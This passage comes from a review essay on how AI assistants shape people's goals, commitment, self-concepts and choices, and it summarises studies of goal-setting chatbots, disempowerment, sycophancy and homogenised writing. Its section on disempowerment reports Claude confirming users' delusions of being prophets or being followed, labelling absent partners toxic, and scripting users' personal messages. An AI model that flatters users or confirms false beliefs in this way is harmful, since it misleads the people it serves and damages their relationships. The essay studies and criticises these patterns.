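When the model wrote people's goals, the loss of ownership accounted for a larger drop in commitment among those with low self-efficacy. The drop was 1.57 points among people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy and 1.01 points among those one standard deviation above. The difference is fairly modest, since allowing the effect of authorship to vary with self-efficacy explained only an extra 1.5% of the variation in ownership.

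Chi and colleagues find this troubling because, they say, people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals. They base this claim on earlier work and didn't measure who asks for help. If they are right, an assistant that responds to a hesitant user by doing more of the writing may leave that user less committed than a confident user would be.

### Guiding people to write their own

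The clerk's husband affirmed her by standing back while she questioned the doctors. Similarly, an assistant can ask questions that help the user write a better goal herself.

Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested this with 543 people in the UK, who each set one goal with one of five chatbots. The first and simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then recorded what people typed. The second guided people through the process in fixed steps. The third added examples suited to the person's goal, and the fourth added feedback, such as pointing out that a goal had no date. The fifth did all of this.

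Coders scored how specific each goal was. They also scored its if-then plan, which ties an action to a situation (for example, "If it's Tuesday lunchtime, I'll phone the ward").

| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | If-then plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
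| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All of these | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance and feedback both improved the goals and plans, but adding only examples to the guidance didn't improve them further. Better goals didn't make people more committed, and people who used the full chatbot had a significantly weaker intention to act than those who used the simplest one. The evidence on commitment is less clear. The two groups' averages differ by 0.26 points, but the paper's formal test puts the difference at 0.10, which is not significant. Even the larger figure is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the gap Chi and colleagues found when the model wrote the goals.

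Schimpf and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People may realize how demanding a goal is once they have to say when and how they will pursue it, or repeated requests for detail may make the goal feel less freely chosen. They didn't test these explanations or check whether anyone acted on their goals.

A second experiment did check. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three goals in one of three ways. One group wrote their goals without help. Another first answered a written questionnaire about their work, what energised them and what mattered most to them. The third discussed much the same topics with "Leon", an AI career coach built on Claude Sonnet, and settled on goals with it.

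The researchers analysed the 323 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks. After two weeks, participants who had no help rated their progress at 3.02 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.34 for those who used the questionnaire and 3.45 for those who used the coach. The coach group's ratings were significantly higher than those of the group without help (d = 0.33), but not significantly higher than the questionnaire group's (d = 0.08).

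This comparison is a reason for caution about studies that don't include a written alternative. For instance, *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) found that a coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks compared with a waiting list, but a worksheet might have done the same.

The coaching experiment also measured self-concordance, by asking people why they were pursuing each goal:

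self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external)

Each term is a rating, from 1 to 5, of how much a person pursues a goal because it is enjoyable (intrinsic), because it seems important (identified), to avoid guilt or shame (introjected), or because of other people or circumstances (external). If the clerk rates her nursing goal 4, 5, 2 and 1, it scores (4 + 5) − (2 + 1) = 6. A promotion she wants mainly to please her husband might get 2, 2, 4 and 5, for a score of −5. Because people rate their reasons, the formula measures autonomous motivation at least as directly as fit with a person's values.

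Self-concordance hardly differed between the three groups, but people who used the coach felt more accountable for their progress than those who used the questionnaire (d = 0.43). In the researchers' mediation analysis, accountability explained the coach's advantage over the questionnaire, though that advantage was so small that it may not have been real. Feeling accountable for a goal is also different from wanting it, and after two weeks, people who felt more accountable scored slightly lower on self-concordance (r = −.15).

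Two features of the experiment make the coach and questionnaire groups harder to compare. People had to spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 gave up, so those who finished may have been unusually persistent. Also, 40% of the goals people set with the coach were unrelated to their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group, so the groups were often reporting progress on different kinds of goals.

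Another trial suggests that an assistant's guidance can make people less sure of their plans even when they write their own answers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from a four-day programme in which people reflected on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly the same questions in a written journal. In the larger of its two studies, people who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The agent had almost never answered the questions for them, so that can't explain the change.

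The transcripts suggest that the agent pressured participants to decide. Someone writing in a journal can leave an answer at "I'm not sure", but when participants declined to choose between options, the agent almost always asked again. The choices they then made were the most weakly worded in all the conversations. The more often the agent asked participants to decide, the more doubts they had at the end, even after accounting for the doubts they began with (a coefficient of .25). But the agent kept asking because people were undecided, so their indecision may have caused both the questions and the later doubts. Of 32 such tests, this was the only one that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running so many.

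### If the user edits or co-writes

Chi and colleagues recommend that users write a first draft and let the model suggest changes, but their study had no group that did this. Research they cite on AI writing suggests it could help, since people feel more ownership of a text when they have more influence over it or give the model longer instructions.

A third group of this kind would show whether people can have most of the model's clarity and still feel that a goal is theirs. If they also acted on their goals as often as people who wrote alone, developers would have good reason to build assistants that way. But the result wouldn't reveal why it worked, because someone who drafts a goal both chooses it and words it. Researchers would need to separate the two:

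| | The user writes the words | The model writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal | Tested by Chi and colleagues | Not tested |
| The model chooses the goal | Not tested | Tested by Chi and colleagues |

If choosing the goal matters most, people should be nearly as committed when they pick a goal and the model only words it as when they write it themselves. The clerk could then tell her assistant that she wants to try nursing, let it set the dates and numbers, and stay nearly as committed. If wording matters too, leaving those details to the assistant would make her somewhat less committed.

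The AEA RCT Registry entry *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* describes a trial with about 4,000 jobseekers that bears on how far an assistant should go after the goal is settled. For some jobseekers, the AI support stops at a recommendation, while for others it also includes persuasion and help acting on the advice.

Co-writing could also make a goal feel more like the user's own without making it so. If the assistant suggests management and the clerk changes "two applications" to "three", she may feel that she wrote the goal, although the idea came from the assistant. Researchers can't distinguish affirmation from a successful Pygmalion influence using ownership ratings alone. As with couples, they would need to record people's ideals beforehand.

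### Whether an unowned goal is safer

A user might be better off not feeling attached to a goal an assistant wrote, because she can easily drop it. Schimpf and colleagues make a similar suggestion about their chatbots, that lower commitment could keep people from sticking with goals that turn out not to suit them once spelled out. If the clerk's assistant made too much of one bad week and wrote "resign by March", it would be good if she ignored it.

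But weak commitment protects people only if they drop the goals that don't suit them and keep the ones that do. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how well each goal suited the person, so nobody knows whether participants dropped the unsuitable ones. Some may have dropped goals that would have done them good, particularly people with low self-efficacy, whose commitment suffered most.

The protection also depends on users noticing that a goal came from elsewhere. Participants in the New Year experiment knew that a model had written their goals, and saw them all at once. The clerk and her assistant could develop a goal over several months, using her own phrases, until it felt like something she had always wanted. She would then find it harder to drop, even if the assistant had steered her toward it.

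Low commitment also does little to stop someone from carrying out a goal that takes a single act. A person who sets out to volunteer for forty hours has many chances to stop, but she could send a resignation, or a personal message that an assistant wrote, while only half meaning it.

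## What happens when assistants agree with users or decide for them?

Some people have sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then later told Claude that the words weren't really their own. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 such cases, which they found in 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

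### How the researchers rated conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form of disempowerment potential. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Anthropic develops Claude and employs two of the study's four authors.

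| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

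If the payroll clerk asked whether to leave her job and the assistant helped her work out what mattered to her, the conversation would rate "none". If she regularly asked it whether she was a good daughter, that would rate "moderate" for value judgements.

Severe cases are rare, but assistants have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

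The average also combines topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or society. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations, the rate was close to zero. The rate for education and careers was below 1% in Anthropic's figures, so by this measure the clerk's questions about nursing courses would be fairly low-risk, unlike her conversations about her husband. Rates were also higher among users in distress or going through a major upheaval, which might describe the clerk in the week her father went into hospital.

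In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The result is also little evidence that the model's "severe" ratings are accurate. Severe cases are so rare that if the model mistakenly rated even a few in every thousand ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes could outnumber the real cases.

### Confirmed identities, verdicts and scripts

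Another model grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so what follows describes patterns and not individual users.

In one group of conversations, users said they were prophets, divine beings or chosen for a mission, and Claude emphatically agreed. These users treated each confirmation as evidence and made larger claims. Other users suspected that colleagues or government agencies were following them, and Claude accepted coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, this kind of agreement was the most common mechanism, and Claude rarely made things up. The beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt, but beliefs about the user's own identity and abilities were also common.

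Claude's value judgements were usually about people outside the conversation. Users described a partner's behaviour and asked whether it was manipulation, and Claude called the partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Suppose the clerk reports that her husband brought up the mortgage again when she mentioned nursing. An assistant that calls him controlling has heard only her side, and perhaps only when she was upset. If she believes the assistant, she may stop listening to her husband, who could have helped her become a nurse.

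When users wanted help with actions, Claude typically wrote a complete script. Some users asked what to say to a romantic interest at every step, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users often sent these texts with little or no change. This group is the most likely to include the users who later said things like "it wasn't me".

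Anthropic also let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. But more than half of the conversations involved handing over a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo.

### Why potential is not harm

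A transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did next. Two users might ask Claude to write the same message ending a relationship. One has been sure for months but can't find the words, while the other is angry and will regret it by morning. If their transcripts were identical, they would get the same rating.

Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

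The researchers also looked for evidence that the potential had been realised, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found such evidence for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant. They found no cases for value judgements, but we would expect that even if such cases were common, because a user who has taken on the assistant's view of her marriage would think that she now sees it clearly.

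The same problem affects the study's evidence about change over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these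 mattered most.

### When the assistant takes the user's side

Experiments can test whether agreement changes people, because researchers decide who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

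Human answers to general requests for advice endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This apparently means 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate, and would put the models at about 87%. That figure excludes replies that took no clear position, and the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 questions.

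They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to endorse or criticise their behaviour. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

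| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising and changing one's own behaviour. Neither the style nor the label significantly affected these ratings. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain this difference.

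These experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap could have arisen because agreement made people more self-righteous, criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been in the right, and persuading them to apologise would not have helped them.

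Participants rated the agreeable replies as better, and their stated likelihood of returning for similar questions was about 13% higher. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this intention, which participants stated after one exchange. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed people for longer and found that conversations with agreeable assistants also changed how users approached the people close to them.

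Some of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a million conversations sought personal guidance. Of these, 9% included sycophantic behaviour, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures aren't comparable with the 51% from Reddit, because Anthropic's classifier looked for behaviour such as excessive praise and backing down under pressure, and the user was often not in the wrong.

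### Agreement that leaves ideals untouched

Cheng and colleagues use "affirm" to mean that sycophantic models endorse what users did or already believe. Couples researchers use the word differently. For them, whether someone is affirmed depends on that person's ideals.

Sycophancy can be either enhancement or verification, depending on what the user seems to want to hear. The assistant is enhancing if the clerk writes that she handled her father's discharge badly and it replies that she was magnificent. It is verifying if she writes that she is hopeless with strangers and it agrees.

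Neither reply takes her wish to be a nurse into account. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies are rewarding because they support people's existing self-concept without requiring them to change or reflect. In the Chapel Hill couples, by contrast, one predictor of movement toward the ideal self was a partner who challenged the person to become it.

Agreement can also work against a user's ideal. Suppose the clerk wants to be more patient, as she will need to be on a ward. One evening she snaps at her mother, and an assistant tells her she was only setting a boundary. This makes her feel better and gives her a reason not to practise patience. In the couples researchers' terms this is disaffirmation, although it would feel like support. The drop in participants' willingness to change their behaviour fits this account, but the experimenters didn't ask them who they wanted to be.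 The agreeable model might have been better for someone who wanted to stop apologising for everything.

Verification has its own risk when the assistant also supplies the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) combines a theoretical model with an experiment and concludes that information shaped by a person's hypothesis makes them more confident in it without bringing them closer to the truth. The same could happen with people's beliefs about themselves. If the clerk asks why she is so bad with people, an agreeable assistant will find reasons, and she may become more confident in a belief that her manager could have told her was false.

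There is less evidence that praise inflates people's self-concepts. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that praise raises confidence at first and leads to overconfidence when repeated. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed what users say about sycophancy. Many found it merely irritating, and only about 0.26% worried that it inflated people's sense of importance. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the people whose self-image had grown the most would be the least likely to complain.

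### Do people do what an assistant advises?

Users often say they follow an assistant's personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

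Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received suggestions. The rate stayed above 60% even for advice that a model rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. The researchers had given the chatbot personal details about a random half of the people who discussed a problem, which raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. An assistant that remembers months of conversation would have far more details to draw on.

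These rates look high compared with the New Year experiment, in which fewer than half of people took steps toward at least two of the three goals a model had written for them. The two studies measured different things, but a real difference is also plausible because people in the advice trial chose the problem, could object to suggestions and could act on whichever one suited them.

However, participants who said they followed the advice may not have been influenced much by it. Their answers were self-reported, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped they would. Others may have followed advice to do what they already intended. If the clerk had already planned to visit a nursing school's open day and the chatbot suggested going, she could truthfully say she followed its advice.

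The advice also didn't leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, and by the follow-up the groups' well-being didn't differ. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both take advice and start to feel better.

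The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show that advice from an assistant is useless. It also measured general well-being, and three weeks is a short time to benefit from a career change. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, though they estimate that fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one.

Flattery may make advice more persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues found that a chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. When they later broke the sycophancy measure into parts, they found that people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. They caution that people who invite flattery may also take advice more readily.

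### What users' approval rewards

Among conversations that users rated, those that Sharma and colleagues flagged as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three forms of disempowerment potential, and it matters if developers train assistants on what users like.

Approval ratings were below average when users showed signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. Approval ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. The ratings would therefore be least useful to a developer for identifying the users who had been most misled.

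Developers usually train assistants on the scores of a preference model rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's preference model is meant to favour answers that are honest and harmless as well as helpful. To test whether it penalises disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit them, such as a request to make a moral decision for the user. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of them. If the model penalised disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have fallen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

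So this preference model neither encouraged such answers much nor discouraged them. The prompts were artificial, and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent, sometimes treating identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

Sharma and colleagues suggest another explanation for the approval ratings: people may really want to defer. They don't regard deference as a fault in itself. A clerk who has compared nursing courses for three weeks might gladly let an assistant choose between the last two, and be right to. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by researchers at Google and the firm Gemic, found that 51 daily chatbot users consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of acting for themselves. The finding rests on the users' own accounts, and people who had come to rely too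 much on a chatbot might say the same.

What people seem to want also depends on what researchers ask them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose AI that agrees with them"), reports an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The third chatbot, a popular model with its ordinary settings, had effects close to those of the validating one. Developers might train a different assistant if they asked users what they had learned instead of whether they liked the answer.

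## Do assistants make people's choices and identities more alike?

An assistant causes convergence when it makes its users more alike, which can happen without changing the average. This differs from a common shift, in which all users move in the same direction but may not become any more alike.

### Common shift and convergence

A common shift is a change in the average:

common shift = average score after − average score before

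Convergence is a fall in the differences between people. One way to measure those differences is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean (x̄) across n people:

variance = Σ(x − x̄)² / n

convergence = variance before − variance after

Another way is to average the distance between every pair of people. The table shows four users who rate their own ambition from 0 to 10, and three ways their scores might change.

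| | Scores | Average | Variance | Average distance between two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Everyone gains a point | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Everyone moves toward the middle | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 1.7 |

When everyone gains a point, the four become more ambitious but stay just as different from each other. When they instead move toward the middle, the average stays at 5 but most of the differences between them disappear, so a researcher who checked only the average would miss the change.

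The last row combines the two. We would expect this pattern if an assistant had a fixed profile, here an ambition of 8, and moved every user part of the way toward it. Moving everyone halfway halves the difference between any two users, and a second such move would leave a quarter of the original difference. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses similar averaging models to study how writers who share a language model could come to write alike, and compares shared language models with personalised ones. If each user's assistant had a different profile, users wouldn't necessarily become more alike.

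Rahman and colleagues found a shift toward personal focus. This is closest to the second row, because participants moved in a common direction but their priorities did not detectably converge. Self-ratings in Li and colleagues' experiment may have converged slightly, but participants answering less erratically could explain that.

### When an agent does the choosing

Some assistants now work as agents that, for example, book a restaurant instead of suggesting one. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) studied how the variety of people's choices changes when an agent makes them.

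The researchers used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, they drew 50 pairs of pages the user already followed, and GPT-4o chose one page from each pair. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised agent had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line description based on their status updates. A choice counted as more distinctive if fewer people in the dataset followed the page, so choosing Edith Piaf (69 followers) was more distinctive than choosing Eminem (12,353).

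Both agents leaned toward popular pages. The generic agent's choices were less distinctive than the users' own preferences (d = 0.21), as were the personalised agent's (d = 0.08). Both effects are small. Because users followed both pages in each pair, the researchers picked one at random to represent their preferences, rather than using a choice the users had made between the two. The agents could choose only among pages the users already liked, which left little room to change their tastes, so these figures may understate the effect of an agent with more options.

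In a second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and agents chose the same number from the same list. The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own (d = 2.20), as expected given that it had no information to distinguish one person from another. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, and its choices were more distinctive than people's own (d = 0.74).

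But personalisation doesn't necessarily preserve individuality. With most kinds of personalisation, people with unusual tastes were no more likely than anyone else to get unusual choices from their agent. So an agent can make someone stand out without reflecting how they differ from other people.

Personalised agents also tended to narrow the range of each person's choices. On Facebook, they reduced the spread of topics (d = 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent). In the second study, the spread across categories stayed about the same, but the items became more similar to each other (d = 0.18). If the payroll clerk's agent is personalised to her goal of becoming a nurse, it might pick mostly hospital dramas for her. Her list would be very different from her neighbour's, but she might never come across the sailing documentary that would have given her another idea.

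Letting an AI sort the options had much less effect than letting it choose. In the second study, some participants saw the list in random order, while others saw it in a generic or personalized order picked by ChatGPT. All of them could browse the full list, and the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were.

### Advice that brings opposite sides closer

A sycophantic assistant might make people's choices less alike by encouraging cautious people to be more cautious and bold people to be bolder. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 US adults and 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares.

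Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, or after chatting for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One behaved like an ordinary assistant. The researchers told the other to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The main measure was the gap between the two sides:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

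The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. The researchers surveyed 249 experts, and 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations were supportive and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore did widen the gap, but the ordinary chatbot had some other effect that narrowed it by more.

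Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the advice contained useful information and that people who expect flattery allow for it. Suppose the clerk is inclined to put 20% of her savings into shares and a colleague 80%. The assistant's information points to 50% for both, but the assistant shifts its answer toward what each wants to hear. Both expect a shift of 10 points, correct for it, and settle halfway between their first idea and the corrected figure.

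| | The clerk | Her colleague | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Usual flattery: they hear 40 and 60, and correct both to 50 | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Heavy flattery: they hear 10 and 90, and correct only to 20 and 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Users correct for the usual amount of flattery, so they recover the information and move closer. If the flattery is heavy, they correct too little, hear their own opinions repeated and stay where they were.

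Some of the results fit this account. On questions with a right answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, as we would expect if they had learned to discount flattery. But they may differ from less frequent users in other ways. Longer chats weren't associated with more convergence, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

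Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. People have preferred agreement to criticism in other experiments, but they may not want as much agreement as possible.

The gap between two groups can shrink without individuals becoming more alike. Suppose that, of the four users in the earlier example, those scoring 2 and 4 lean down and those scoring 6 and 8 lean up. The gap between the groups' averages is 4. If the first pair's scores change to 1 and 7 and the second pair's to 3 and 9, the gap falls to 2, but the variance across all four users doubles from 5 to 10.

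The decisions were also mostly about money, estimates and treatment of strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may affect people more when their identity is at stake, and cite Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts. The clerk might discount an assistant's praise for her savings plan but still believe it when it calls her a born carer.

### Writing and cultural style

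There is more evidence on writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

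The researchers scored how similar essays were in meaning and style, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays also became more alike within each country. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the statistical tests treated overlapping pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But in a separate test, the two countries' essays were also harder to tell apart with suggestions. A program trained to identify the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

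The Indian participants' writing changed more than the Americans'. Without suggestions, the Indians used a less varied vocabulary than the Americans. With suggestions, the Indians' vocabulary became more varied and the Americans' stayed the same, so the difference disappeared.

People's descriptions of their own culture also became more generic. One participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". There is less evidence that people's preferences changed. The model always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but Indians who saw suggestions wrote about Christmas about as often (5 of 36) as those who saw none (3 of 24).

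*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found changes in people's arguments as well as their style. The researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model closely resembled one another, and the share that took no side was 69% higher than among people without the model. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those written without it.

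Participants decided how much to use the model, so those with no strong opinion may have relied on it most. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes in a shared direction. The models' versions were more alike than the originals and unlike any essay the students had written. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes altered a student's conclusion.

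People who write more alike may still think differently. For example, two users might both start writing about "setting boundaries" in their diaries and still want very different lives. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that programmers submitted to contests on the website Kaggle. The code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that programmers' approaches to the problems did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar result in 880,000 texts, whose language became more uniform while their core content stayed the same. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), by contrast, argues that language models also make people's perspectives and reasoning more alike.

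Switching between assistants may not restore much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different companies' models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that example and points out that the study lacks a matched set of human answers. People's metaphors might also be similar.

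### When sameness does harm

Some convergence is welcome. If people disagree about whether nursing schools accept students over thirty, and an assistant tells them all the truth, their beliefs will converge. People who share an ideal, such as being more patient, would also become more alike if an assistant helped them all move toward it.

The worry is that users will converge on the assistant's profile even when it conflicts with their own ideals, which would be Pygmalion influence on a very large scale. The four users' ambition scores changed from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4, 5, 5 and 6. Whether that was good for them depends on how ambitious they wanted to be.

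| The four users' ideals | Average gap from ideal before | Average gap from ideal after |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1 | 2.5 |

Variance falls equally in both cases, but the first group has moved toward its ideals and the second away from them. A study that measures only similarity can't distinguish the two cases, and none of these experiments recorded who the participants wanted to become.

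People's ideals could also converge, in which case each person might move closer to their own ideal while everyone came to want the same thing. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) argue in *Aspirational Affordances of AI* that people imagine their futures using ideas, images and stories from their culture, which make some lives seem achievable and keep others from coming to mind. They call it "aspirational harm" when AI distorts or reduces those resources so that people struggle to imagine possibilities that matter to them.

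Books and advertisements also promote ideals, but Fazelpour and Magnani argue that AI deserves special attention because a few companies' systems could supply a growing share of these ideals, and often do so in private. The clerk's friends can argue about the nurse in a television drama, but they don't hear how her assistant describes a good nurse. Fazelpour and Magnani's argument is philosophical, and they stress that the same message affects people differently depending on their circumstances and what they already expect of life.

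Convergence can also cause harms that no individual user notices. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a language model made individual stories better but more similar to each other, so anyone reading the whole collection got less variety. Similarly, nursing might be a sensible career suggestion for each of a thousand restless office workers, but not if all of them apply to the same few courses.

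A shift that all users share can matter as much as convergence, even if it leaves them no more alike. If every user came to care a little more about status, they would vary as much as before, but their families and colleagues might notice the change.

### How little is known about life goals

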